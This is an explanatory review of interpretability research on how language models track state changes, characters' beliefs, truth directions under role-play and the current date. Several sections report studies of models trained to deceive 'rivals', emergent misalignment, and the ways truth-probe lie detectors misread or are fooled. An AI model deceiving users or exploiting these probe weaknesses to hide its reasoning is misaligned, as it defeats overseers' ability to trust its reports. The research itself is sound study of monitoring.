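> The peach is in Box 1. The book is in Box 2. Put the watch into Box 1. Remove the watch from Box 1. Box 1 contains the

The right continuation is "peach". Tang and colleagues studied each kind of instruction separately, and their results together suggest that CodeLlama handles this text roughly as follows:

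1. At "Box 1" in the "put" sentence, attention heads record the watch's position in the text. Other heads do the same for the peach in the opening list.
2. At "watch" in the "remove" sentence, the activations come to contain a signal that this object has gone, which the researchers call a "remove tag".
3. At "Box 1" in the last sentence, heads attend to earlier mentions of Box 1 and collect the positions of the peach and the watch.
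4. These positions reach the final "the", where heads attend to the two objects and make both words more likely.
5. The remove tag makes "watch" less likely relative to the other objects, so "peach" comes out ahead.

The model keeps both the peach and the watch available, and the tag makes it less likely to choose the watch. It never replaces the list of both items with a list containing only the peach.

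The evidence for the "put" steps comes from activation patching. The researchers replaced CodeLlama's activations at the final "the" with those from another text that had different objects in a different order. CodeLlama then named objects from the text it was reading, but chose those at the positions the other text indicated. The copied activations therefore carried positions rather than names. This result describes how the model chooses its first word, which was right 91% of the time after a "put" instruction. The model gave the complete contents only 19% of the time, usually naming either the original objects or the new one but not both.

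For "remove", patching is less suitable because the result is the absence of a word. Tang and colleagues instead trained a probe to read whether an object was present, removed or never there, and then erased what the probe had found. For a single direction *w* of length 1, erasing means replacing an activation *x* with

x′ = x − (x · w)w

The new activation scores zero along *w*. For example, if *x* is (5, 0) and *w* is (0.6, 0.8), then *x* scores 3 and *x*′ = (3.2, −2.4) scores 1.92 − 1.92 = 0.

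Activations at both the object's name and the box number let the probe detect that the object had been removed. Erasing this information at the name, in early layers, made CodeLlama list the removed object again. Erasing it at the box number did not, although the activations there are more useful because they show which box the object left. So the removal tag that affects the answer marks the object as removed from everywhere. The researchers could not trace how this tag lowers the probability of the object's name.

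This shortcut works in the original test because no object is ever in two boxes. Tang and colleagues predicted it would fail on three new kinds of text and wrote 300 examples of each. The table shows how often the models wrongly left out the object.

| Text | Right answer includes | CodeLlama 13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box 3 holds the hat. Remove the hat from Box 0. Box 3 contains… | hat | 84% | 49% |
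| Box 0 and Box 3 each hold a pill. Remove the pill from Box 0. Box 3 contains… | pill | 56% | 27% |
| The peach is in Box 1. Remove it, then put it in Box 0. Box 0 contains… | peach | 62% | 1% |

The hat example is the weakest evidence, because a sensible reader might assume that "Box 0" was a slip and take the hat out of Box 3. The pill example can't be explained that way. When the researchers erased the remove tag in CodeLlama's failures, the missing object returned in 66% of the hat cases and 73% of the pill cases, but in only 24% of the peach cases. Erasing the tag doesn't give the model the information that the "put" came after the "remove". Llama almost never made the peach error, so it must have some way to account for order, at least for two instructions.

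### Characters who missed a change

A character in a story may not know about the latest change. In the classic false-belief test, Maxi puts chocolate in a blue cupboard and leaves, and somebody moves it to a green one. A reader should be able to say that the chocolate is in the green cupboard but that Maxi thinks it is in the blue one.

In a 2024 study by Zhu and colleagues, described in the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), linear probes could read the character's belief and the actual state separately from two 7-billion-parameter models. But many models' predictions don't reliably distinguish the two. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, only 14 of 41 open-weight models were clearly sensitive to whether the character had seen the move. The best models were right 74.5% of the time, and people 82.7%. *Mechanist* (2026) traced the use of beliefs in Pythia 1B to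 a few "belief heads", which formed during pretraining as the model's performance improved.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, investigated how the information reaches the answer. They needed pairs of stories that differed in only one respect, so they built a dataset called *CausalToM* (ToM is short for theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think). Each story has two characters, two objects and two states. In one story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee.

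| Added to the story | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | What does Bob believe the bottle contains? | beer |
| Nothing | What does Bob believe the cup contains? | unknown |
| Bob can observe Carla's actions. | What does Bob believe the cup contains? | coffee |

The prompt also states that characters form beliefs only by acting or watching, and that the model should answer "unknown" when a character has no belief. Three of 15 models, the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2.5 14B, scored above 80% both with and without sentences about who can see whom. The main experiments used Llama 3 70B on 80 samples that it answered correctly.

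No character in the CausalToM stories has a false belief, because each container is filled only once. Bob is either right about its contents or has no belief about them. The stories therefore test whether models separate what a character knows from what only the reader knows, which is easier than Maxi's case.

### The lookback mechanism

Prakash and colleagues found that language models use a mechanism similar to a cloakroom ticket system, which the researchers call a *lookback*. A cloakroom attendant pins one copy of a number to a coat and gives another to the coat's owner. When the owner returns with the number, the attendant finds the coat with the matching copy. The number is the *source reference*, the copy on the coat is the *address*, the owner's copy is the *pointer*, and the coat is the *payload*.

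In a transformer, the address and payload sit together in the residual stream of an earlier token, and the pointer sits at a later one. Attention does the matching. It turns the later token's vector into a query *q* and each earlier token's vector into a key *k*, and gives each earlier token *s* a weight proportional to

exp(q · kₛ / √d)

where *d* is the number of entries in *q*. Suppose that the pointer produces the query (2, 0), and that the addresses at "coffee" and "beer" produce the keys (2, 0) and (0, 2). The products are 4 and 0. Dividing by √2 gives 2.83 and 0, whose exponentials are about 16.9 and 1. "Coffee" therefore gets about 94% of the attention between the two, and mostly its payload moves forward.

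The numbers on the tickets are *ordering IDs*, signals that mark whether a character, object or state comes first or second in the story, whatever its name. Here Bob is C1 and Carla is C2, the bottle is O1 and the cup is O2, and beer is S1 and coffee is S2. For the question "What does Carla believe the cup contains?", the process runs as follows:

1. *Storing.* At "beer", the model stores the address (C1, O1) with the payload S1. At "coffee", it stores the address (C2, O2) with the payload S2.
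2. *Pointing.* The question names Carla and the cup, so C2 and O2 reach the last token of the prompt, the colon after "Answer", where they form a pointer.
3. *Binding lookback.* The pointer (C2, O2) matches the address at "coffee", and attention brings back S2.
4. *Answer lookback.* S2 now serves as a pointer itself. It matches another address at "coffee", also S2, and attention brings back the word "coffee".

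This partly answers the question of whether models store a picture or retrieve events. The model stores an address beside each drink as it reads, but it selects a drink only when it reaches the question, much as CodeLlama does with the boxes.

### Finding the steps by patching

In the most convincing experiment, Llama 3 70B gives an answer that neither prompt would produce alone. The model reads the story above, where the right answer is "coffee". In another version, Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea, so the right answer is "tea", which is S1 there. The researchers copied the vector at the final colon from the tea version into the coffee version.

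Copying the vector after layer 56 of the model's 80 layers changed the answer to "tea" in all 80 cases, because the vector already contained that word. Copying it between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", because at that stage the vector contained only the pointer S1, which refers to tea in one story and beer in the other. If the vector had contained the answer itself or general information about Carla, there would be no reason for "beer" to appear.

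The table shows where patching located each step.

| Patched tokens | What they contain | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Characters and objects in the story | Ordering IDs | 20–34 |
| The two drinks | Addresses and payloads for the binding lookback | 33–38 |
| Final colon | Ordering ID of the right drink | 34–52 |
| Final colon | The drink itself | After 56 |

In the experiment on characters and objects, the researchers swapped the ordering IDs of Bob and Carla and of their containers. The lookback account predicts that this swap alone won't change the answer, because it changes both the addresses and the pointer, so the two still match. The swap alone did have little effect. When the researchers also kept the drinks' vectors fixed, only the pointer changed, and the answer switched to the other drink.

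When the story adds that Bob can see Carla, the model uses a third lookback. It forms a *visibility ID* at that sentence, keeps one copy there as an address, and passes another to later tokens as a pointer. Prakash and colleagues tested this with pairs of stories that differed only in whether one character could see the other, copying activations from the "can observe" version into the other. Copying the visibility sentence's activations at layers 10 to 23 changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink. Copying those of the question and answer tokens worked only after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31, neither worked alone, but copying both did, presumably because the address and the pointer matched again.

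The payload this lookback retrieves is less certain. It may be the ordering ID of the observed character, which would let the model look up what that character did. The experiments use only two characters, so they cannot rule out other possibilities.

Prakash and colleagues got similar results with the two other models. They also tested Llama 3 70B on *BigToM*, an existing set of more varied stories that does include false beliefs. In one experiment, the right answer was "almond milk", which came second in the story. The researchers replaced the vector at the final token with the one from an unrelated story whose answer came first. The model then answered "oat milk", which came first in the original story. This happened when they patched layers 33 to 51, almost the same range as in CausalToM.

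The researchers call the BigToM evidence preliminary because they could not run all the experiments on its stories. The pointers also lay along different directions in activation space in the two datasets. A monitor trained to read beliefs using stories like Bob and Carla's might therefore fail on other texts, even if the model handles both kinds of text in the same way.

### When a belief conflicts with the facts

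Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, tested a direct conflict between belief and reality, in which Anna believes that the cup is blue but it is actually red. They searched for small sets of activation directions that control the model's answer, using versions of Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo 2 with 7 or 14 billion parameters.

One such component holds the colour. When the researchers found it using only questions about what Anna thinks, it also changed answers about the real cup, and this effect was 87% to 95% as large as its effect on the belief questions. The component therefore does not separate belief from reality. A linear probe at the colour word identified with perfect accuracy whether the colour belonged to the belief or to reality, so the model encodes this distinction even though this component does not use it.

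A separate component, which Steele and colleagues call a *router*, selects which colour the model reads out. They took the router from a text in which somebody believes that a different object is green, and inserted it at the end of an unfinished sentence about the cup. The model's answer changed from red to blue in every case, so the insertion had changed whose view the answer reflected without bringing in green from the other text. Removing the belief router from OLMo 2 7B lowered its accuracy on belief questions from 96% to 0%, while removing a random component had almost no effect. This suggests that the model normally uses the directions the search found.

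In these experiments, the text states Anna's belief. In others, the model had to infer a belief from what somebody saw. For example, Anna paints the cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them. Changing which painter Carol saw changed Qwen2.5 7B's answer 99% of the time. In base models, the component found using stated beliefs also controlled answers about inferred beliefs, and the component found using inferred beliefs controlled answers about stated ones. Each kept 74% to 97% of its usual effect, although the two sets of directions overlapped only partly. Steele and colleagues conclude that both kinds of belief use much the same store. They think a lookback fills this store when the model has to infer the belief, but they did not locate that step in the activations.

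### What this suggests about cancelled plans

None of these experiments tested a cancelled plan, so the following is inference. A later cancellation cannot change a model's activations for the original plan. The activations for both stay available, and the model's answer depends on how it combines them. If the model handles cancellation the way CodeLlama handles removal, by tagging the thing cancelled without linking the tag to a particular plan, its errors should resemble those in the box test.

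| Text about plans | Error to expect |
|---|---|
| The council planned to close the bridge and the tunnel. It cancelled the tunnel closure. | The model treats the bridge closure as cancelled too. |
| It cancelled the bridge closure in April and rescheduled it in May. | The model still treats the closure as cancelled. |

The comparison is imperfect. Taking the watch out of the box undoes the earlier "put", so a model can answer a question about the current contents without considering either step, but cancelling a closure leaves it true that the council planned one. A tag that only makes "closure" a less likely answer would help with "What will happen on 1 May?" but could produce a wrong answer to "What had the council planned?" The box test has no questions about what used to be in a box, so it can't show whether models make this mistake.

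The belief experiments suggest how a model might handle people who have not heard the news. If the mayor missed the closure's cancellation, a lookback could retrieve the original plan for a question about the mayor and the cancellation for a question about the council. This requires more than CausalToM tested. Because the closure's status changes, "mayor" and "closure" alone do not determine which status to retrieve, and the model would also have to use who saw what and when. BigToM's false-belief stories are closer to this case, since an object changes without the character noticing, but the evidence from them is incomplete.

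A router might also separate plans from facts. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) found that a component trained to select one kind of non-actual context, such as a counterfactual or a belief, also partly controls other kinds. The study covers nine kinds, including dreams, hypotheticals and reported speech, but not plans. Even if plans work the same way, a router that distinguishes a planned closure from the bridge's real state might not detect that the plan has lapsed.

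### Short stories and real documents

A model that seems to understand a familiar story can fail when the story changes slightly. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test by Tomer Ullman in which a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 correctly inferred that a character would expect chocolate, but often gave the same answer when the bag was transparent. GPT-3.5 is old, and Steele and colleagues found that two frontier models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, made no errors on the story about Carol and the painters. But the stories used in the mechanistic studies are at least as simple as Ullman's. Their sentences follow fixed templates, and the answers are usually one word.

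Prakash and colleagues tested the three models they studied on stories with an added character, making three characters, three objects and three states. All three models still succeeded when nobody could see anybody else, but none succeeded consistently when the story specified who could see whom. The researchers had chosen these models because they did well, and analysed only their correct answers. That makes sense for finding out how models succeed, but it doesn't show what happens when they fail.

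Real documents also rarely use the same name for something throughout. The box test always calls the watch "the watch", so a remove tag has an obvious word to attach to. In a council's minutes, a plan might appear first as "the bridge closure" and twenty pages later as "the May works", and the final entry might record that members "agreed not to proceed" without naming it.

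## What counts as true inside a story, a conversation or a role

The sentence "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" is correct in a quiz about *The Lord of the Rings*, but the event never happened, and the sentence has no "might", "if" or "believes" to mark it as unreal. *About the Unreal* (2025) discusses "Superman is strong", which is accurate only relative to a fictional context. In the actual world, it is true that certain publications describe Superman as strong.

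Researchers label such sentences differently. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) label the sentence about Frodo as true in their dataset for *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, while *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) treats statements about fictional cities, medicines and words as neither true nor false.

A language model can also play a role itself. If a user asks it to play a medieval physician, it may say that an imbalance of humours causes fever. True and false statements separate along a "truth direction" in the model's activations. If the activations fall on the "false" side while the model makes this claim, that might seem to show that the model doesn't believe it.

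### Finding a truth direction

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe the usual method in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*. They ran models on true and false statements about six topics, such as the locations of cities, and saved the activations at the last token of each statement. They then chose the layer where the two groups were furthest apart relative to the spread within each group.

Suppose, for simplicity, that each activation is a single number. In one layer, the true statements give 5 and 7 and the false ones 1 and 3. The group averages are 6 and 2, so each is 2 away from the overall average of 4, and the variance between the groups is 2² = 4. Every activation is 1 away from its own group's average, so the variance within the groups is 1, and the ratio of between-group to within-group variance is 4. If another layer has the same averages but every activation is 5 away from its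 group's average, the ratio is 4/25 = 0.16. In Llama 3.1 8B, the ratio was highest in layer 12.

The last step is to fit a linear probe or compute a difference vector in that layer. For the more capable models, the choice of method mattered little. As a control, Bao and colleagues repeated the procedure on a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with random weights. The AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model, so the probes were detecting something the model had learned.

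They also fitted probes to affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones. This checks whether a probe only detects that "Paris" and "France" belong together, in which case it would also give "Paris is not in France" a high score. Any AUROC above 0.5 counted as success, which is a low bar. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama 2 7B, succeeded on four in Llama 3.1 8B, and succeeded on all six in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B. This trend suggests that more capable models represent truth more consistently.

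### From a direction to a belief

The argument that such a probe shows what a model believes needs three premises:

1. The probe tracks truth, and not something that usually accompanies it, such as how likely a sentence is or which answer the prompt calls for.
2. The probe's score means the same thing in every context.
3. The model uses the information that the probe reads.

If all three premises hold, a high score for a statement is good evidence that the model takes the statement to be true. Success on negated statements gives the first premise some support, but the score could still reflect the expected answer rather than the true one. Developers train assistants to tell the truth, so in ordinary conversations the true answer is nearly always the expected one.

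### Truth or the expected answer

Jayabahu (2026) separated the two in *The Truth Was Never Gone* with a simple game. The prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite.

| User | Secret value | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

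Suppose that a researcher fits a truth probe using only conversations with allies. The labels are the same as they would be for a probe of the prescribed answer, so the result is one probe that could go by either name. Jayabahu calls this *perfect aliasing*. With rivals the two labels are always opposite, and therefore

AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for truth

In one experiment, Jayabahu rewarded Gemma 2 9B for deceiving rivals until it lied to them every time. A probe fitted only on conversations with allies then had an average last-layer AUROC of 0.006 for truth in conversations with rivals. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the truth could still be read from them. The first probe's low score therefore doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth. That probe had ranked the rival conversations by something much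 closer to the answer the model was rewarded for giving.

The second probe had about twice as many training examples, which may account for part of the improvement. The prompt also states the value, so the probe may have found only a copy of it. In a harder version, the model had to work out the value by comparing two quantities. The probe then stayed at chance through layer 16 before rising to 1.000, which is evidence against simple copying. However, Jayabahu did not reproduce the full contrast in this version.

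Testing a probe on honest answers won't reveal the problem. Jayabahu tested two probes on one wording of the instruction to deceive rivals. One had been fitted on that wording and the other on a different wording. Both scored perfectly on held-out conversations with allies. On conversations with rivals, the probe fitted on the same wording had an AUROC for truth of 0.080, while the probe fitted on the different wording had 0.986.

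*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in more natural text. Three models answered questions in the role of 15 characters with false beliefs, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. An answer counted as false if it contradicted what the same model said as an ordinary assistant.

The researchers then tested eight probes from earlier work. In the first test, the true answers followed the ordinary assistant's prompt and the false ones followed the character's, so a probe could succeed merely by detecting which prompt it was. In the second test, both answers followed the character's prompt. Three further tests set truth against one other property:

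- *Likelihood.* Earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, which makes the next wrong answer more likely.
- *The character's belief.* The character privately believes something false but may or may not say so.
- *Compliance.* The wrong answer follows a formatting instruction and the right one breaks it.

The table gives the AUROC for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
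|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On the compliance test, all but one of the earlier probes scored the wrong answers above the right ones, and that one did badly elsewhere. The new probe was trained on both facts in a chat and questions where the prompt required the wrong answer. As in Jayabahu's game, the solution was to include training examples in which the true answer differs from the expected one.

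The new probe's perfect scores on likelihood and compliance are unsurprising, because its training examples separated truth from both. Its score of 0.98 on the characters' answers is more impressive. But there are probably other things a probe can confuse with truth. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three special tests but only 0.17 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

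### Frodo and the boiling point of water

Even a probe that passes all these tests may detect truth within a story as well as truth about the actual world. Ying and colleagues trained probes on five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. A probe trained only on facts like the boiling point of water will therefore tend to score "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" above a false statement about the same story.

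A high score along the shared direction doesn't show by itself that the model represents a statement as describing the real world, so this result doesn't mean that the model represents Mordor as a real place. A person who marks the sentence about Frodo "true" in a quiz understands it as a claim about the book, and a model may represent it in a similar way. Some other direction could separate fact from fiction, but this experiment did not look for one.

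The new probe by von Klinski and colleagues had the most trouble with fictional characters, perhaps because it responds partly to what is true in the story. If Orwell's Party member denies that there is more than one legal party, for example, the denial is false of Britain but true in the novel.

Ying and colleagues also report that probes trained on the five basic kinds of statement did poorly on two other sets, with an AUROC of only about 0.55. One set contained answers that a model had changed to agree with a user who claimed expertise. The other contained true and false statements that followed a request to pretend to be dishonest. But a probe trained on all the sets together did well on every one, and the researchers conclude that a general truth direction exists.

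That conclusion seems to give the probe too much credit. In the second set, the researchers count *true* statements as lies because the user has asked for false ones. A probe that succeeds on both this set and ordinary facts must score a true statement high in one context and low in the other. It has therefore learned something closer to whether a statement is what the user expects than to whether it is true.

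### Premises in the prompt

Some dependence on context is desirable. Nobody can tell whether "The children are wet" is true without knowing which children it refers to. If the text has already mentioned four children playing in water, the sentence is probably true. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) used sentence pairs like this in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, along with premises and conclusions from school science.

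One probe for Llama 2 7B was trained only on science conclusions without premises. It gave these conclusions an average probability of 50%. Supporting premises raised this to 78%, and contradicting premises lowered it to 24%. A direction found in isolated statements therefore also reflects what the rest of the prompt implies.

The probe's probability also changes in response to text that should make no difference. When Schouten and colleagues replaced the premises with unrelated sentences or random characters, the probability moved about as much as it did with the real premises. Training the probe on texts that included premises reduced this error to between 50% and 60% of the effect of the real premises.

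Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) measured how much the direction itself turns when the prompt includes a relevant passage. For each statement in *How Context Shapes Truth*, they computed the difference between the activations for a true and a false response, once without the passage and once with it. The angle θ between these two vectors, *v* and *w*, comes from

cos θ = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

where |v| is the length of *v*. For example, the angle between (1, 0) and (1, 1) is 45 degrees. In four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, the vectors were almost at right angles in the early layers and closest in the middle ones, but they never coincided. Passages that contradicted the model's parametric knowledge turned the vector further than passages that agreed with it.

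The two responses come from prompts that tell the model to support or reject the statement. Each vector therefore also contains the difference between supporting and rejecting, which may account for part of the turn.

### Conversations that reverse the direction

The strongest evidence against a fixed meaning comes from Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions, filled in "Yes" or "No" as the model's answer, and read the activation at that word. A probe learned which answers were factual. To see how well it separated the two answers, they computed a *margin score*:

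margin = Σᵢ [φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻)]

Here φ is the probe's score, qᵢ is a question, and aᵢ⁺ and aᵢ⁻ are its factual and non-factual answers. Suppose the question is whether sound can travel through a vacuum. If "No" scores 3 and "Yes" scores −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If a conversation changes those scores to −1 and 2, the question adds −3 instead. A negative total means the probe now generally scores the non-factual answers higher.

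A short prompt was enough to produce this reversal. The user announced that it was "opposite day" and asked for the opposite of every real answer, and two examples followed. The margin for basic science questions then became negative. The probe might have been tracking the expected answer, so the researchers fitted a new probe that was also trained on opposite-day questions, still labelled by the facts. This remedy is much the same as Jayabahu's. The researchers used the new probe for the main experiments that follow.

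In one conversation, a chatbot discussed whether it was conscious. In another, it described the spiritual power of chakras and ended up calling itself a god. Both conversations made the new probe's margin negative for questions about their own topic, but had little effect on its scores for general science questions. Gemma's accuracy also fell from 78% to 0% on questions about chakras, but only from 99% to 95% on general facts.

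Gemma had not written its side of either conversation. The researchers replayed existing text as if Gemma had produced it, and repeating the first conversation with Gemma's own replies gave similar results. Several variations help to explain what was happening:

- When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the scores swung back and forth with the side that was speaking.
- When the chatbot in the chakra conversation went on to criticise its earlier answers, the scores moved part of the way back.
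- When the model had instead written a science fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, the scores hardly changed. A story about a conscious language model with Gemma's name had a somewhat larger effect, but still much less than the conversations.

Lampinen and colleagues interpret the changes as role-play rather than new beliefs. The argument between two copies is good evidence for this, since we wouldn't expect a model that had changed its mind to change it again with every speaker. The weak effect of the stories also suggests that false content alone isn't enough to cause the changes, and that it matters whether the model has spoken in support of the claim.

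The experiment covers only a few conversations, and whether language models are conscious is not settled, so the questions about chakras are a better test. It is also unclear which premise the reversals refute. Training on opposite day separates truth only from the answers expected under an instruction to say the opposite. In a long conversation, an answer might instead be expected because it fits what the speaker has said so far. If the probe always tracked this fit, its meaning never changed, and it was never a truth probe. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports a related result for short factual dialogues with Qwen2.5 7B, where a fixed truth probe moved with the answer that the model kept.

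### Fifteen historical roles

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) found much less change. They studied 15 historical roles, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and generic figures such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each role, they compared two sets of statements that are false today and cover similar topics. People of the time believed the first set but would have rejected the second. For Darwin, the first set includes the claim that a "luminiferous aether" carries light. Since both sets are false, a difference between them should reflect the role and not the facts.

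The researchers put Llama 3.3 70B into these roles in several ways. They gave it a prompt describing the character, or had it read up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life. In *persona finetuning*, they trained it further on 300 answers in the character's voice. *Character training* was a longer process that taught the model to prefer replies that fit the character's outlook, and then to describe itself as that character.

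For comparison, they studied *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave harmfully in unrelated situations. The examples here were bad medical advice, and the misaligned model had no historical role.

With the descriptive prompt alone, the model identified itself as the character in every test, but its activations changed little. False statements that people of the time believed consistently scored higher, relative to other false statements, than they had without the role, but they did not reach the range of true statements.

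The table shows the effect of training, on a scale where 0 is the average score for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

| Training | False claims tested | Shift towards "true" |
|---|---|---|
| Persona finetuning | Beliefs of the character's time | +0.05 |
| Character training | Beliefs of the character's time | +0.12 |
| Emergent misalignment | Denials of atrocities and praise for those responsible | +0.28 |

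Behaviour showed a similar contrast. When challenged on false claims, the persona-finetuned model maintained them 14% of the time, the character-trained model 62% and the misaligned model 56%. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that role-play is mostly shallow, while emergent misalignment changes what a model represents as true.

The first part of this conclusion is better supported than the exact ranking. The last row of the table uses different statements from the other two, and denials of atrocities may be easier to shift than old scientific theories. The figure for character training is also uncertain. The paper gives +0.124 as the shift, but the same number appears later as the gap between the two sets of false statements at layer 30. At layer 56, the layer used for emergent misalignment, that gap is +0.201.

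Training can also rotate the truth direction, so the researchers fitted a new probe to each trained model. This creates the risk Jayabahu describes, that a change in score may come from the new probe and not from the model. For emergent misalignment, the original probe showed an equal or larger shift, which suggests that the new probe did not create the effect. Character training also seemed to lower the scores of modern truths that the character would have rejected, but the original probe did not confirm this.

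### Why the studies seem to disagree

In one study, a conversation reverses the truth direction, while in another, having the model play Darwin barely affects it. The two studies measured quite different things. The characters in von Klinski and colleagues' study provide a third case.

| | Lampinen and colleagues | Sturgeon and colleagues | Von Klinski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text under the probe | "Yes" or "No" after a question | A complete statement | A short answer to a question |
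| Speaker | The model | The user | The model |
| Context | A conversation in which the model has already made related claims | A description of a character, or further training | A brief instruction to play a character |
| Probe's training | Questions, some of them on opposite day | Plain statements outside any chat | Facts in a chat, and questions with a forced wrong answer (new probe) |
| Result | False answers on the topic score higher than true ones | False statements stay well short of the true range | True answers still score higher with the new probe |

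The most obvious difference is who makes the statement. A model playing Darwin could treat a statement in the user's turn as somebody else's claim, whereas its own answers are Darwin's. Von Klinski and colleagues point out that a statement in the user's turn leaves it unclear whether the model would make the statement itself. But the speaker can't be the whole explanation, because Sturgeon and colleagues report that their results hardly changed when they moved the statements to the model's turn, and von Klinski and colleagues' new probe read the model's own answers correctly.

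The model's earlier arguments in the context seem to matter more than its role. A prompt that describes Darwin doesn't mention the aether, let alone show the model defending it, but by the end of the chakra conversation, the model has apparently made a series of related claims. Schouten and colleagues showed that earlier statements in a prompt change the scores of later ones, and the stories about the sun suggest that the effect is stronger when the model has made those statements in earnest.

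The choice of probe could also explain part of the difference. When one direction reverses, another may still separate true answers from false ones, as it did in Jayabahu's game. The new probe from von Klinski and colleagues might still work after the chakra conversation, but they tested it only on single questions and leave longer conversations for future work.

To separate these explanations, researchers would have to apply the same probe to the same statements twice, once after a description of the character and once after a conversation in which the model has defended the claims. None of these studies did so. For now, it is reasonable to say that giving a model a role does not by itself make false claims look true in its activations. People would most want to use a truth probe late in a conversation that has gone wrong, but it would be rash to rely on one there.

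### Whether models use the direction

The evidence for the third premise is the most mixed. Ying and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B along several truth directions while it answered factual questions, and measured how much the log probability of the right answer exceeded that of a wrong one. Steering along directions specific to one kind of statement increased this difference by 0.05 on average, while steering along the direction common to all kinds reduced it by 0.07. Both effects are small, and the steering changed the model's confidence more than its answers.

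Jayabahu found that a direction can work well as a probe but poorly for steering. In the Gemma model that lied to every rival, even strong steering along the direction that identified the true value perfectly made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. The effect of steering can also depend on the conversation. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction that normally pushed Gemma towards "yes" on questions about chakras but pushed it towards "no" after the chakra conversation. They had to read this direction just before the answer, so the result doesn't show whether the model uses the direction that reversed in their main experiments.

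Schouten and colleagues provide the best evidence that a model uses the truth direction. In Llama 2 13B, they moved the activations for a premise towards "false" without changing the text. The probability of conclusions that the premise supported fell by about ten percentage points, and the probability of conclusions that it contradicted rose. The model therefore seems to use a premise's position along the direction when it processes later text. However, the researchers measured these probabilities with the same direction, rather than from what the model went on to say.

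Using the direction in this way would not show that it is about the actual world, because people also draw conclusions from what a novel tells them. If they read that Frodo carried the Ring to Mordor, they can conclude that the Ring reached Mordor. A model could infer this in the same way whether or not it represents Mordor as a real place.

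## Which year it is and which document is later

Many statements are true at one time and false at another. "The council plans to close the bridge" was true in March but false by the end of April, because the council had withdrawn the plan. To evaluate such a statement, a model must identify what time the question is about and which of its documents describes that time.

### Four orders

Suppose that a user pastes two notices into a prompt in the wrong order and asks whether the bridge will close on 1 May:

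> 20 April: The council has cancelled the bridge closure planned for 1 May.
>
> 10 March: The council will close the bridge on 1 May.

The answer is no because the cancellation was written later, even though it comes first in the prompt. If we swap only the two dates, the answer becomes yes, since the council must have cancelled one plan in March and adopted another in April. Both notices still concern 1 May and appear in the same order, so only the dates they were written can account for the change.

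| Order | In this example | What it tells the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Events | The council decides on the closure, cancels it, and then 1 May arrives. | What is true at each moment |
| Writing | The closure notice is older than the cancellation. | Which notice gives the council's later decision |
| Prompt | The cancellation comes first. | Nothing, unless whoever assembled the prompt sorted the notices |
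| Training | A model may have learned from the two notices in either order. | Nothing about the bridge |

The order of writing is enough to settle this question only because each notice records a decision the council had just made. If a newspaper article on 25 April described the March plan, it would be the latest of the three documents, but it wouldn't reinstate the closure. Someone who asks what the council intended in March needs the older notice.

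### The year that verb tense implies

When a prompt doesn't give today's date, a model can infer it only from what it learned in training. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) used two methods to measure which year models assume it is.

The *implied year*, which they call the associative current year, comes from verb tense. The model continues a phrase such as "In 2015 there", and the researchers compare the probability of the past forms "was" and "were" with that of "is", "are" and "will". The implied year is the first year *y* in the tested range for which

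P(was, were | "In *y* there") < P(is, are, will | "In *y* there")

For example, if the past forms get 60% and the others 35% for 2022, but 40% and 55% for 2023, the implied year is 2023.

The *stated year*, or declarative current year, is the year the model outputs when prompted for the current year. The researchers average the years it outputs across ten prompts, such as a request for a story that begins with the current year.

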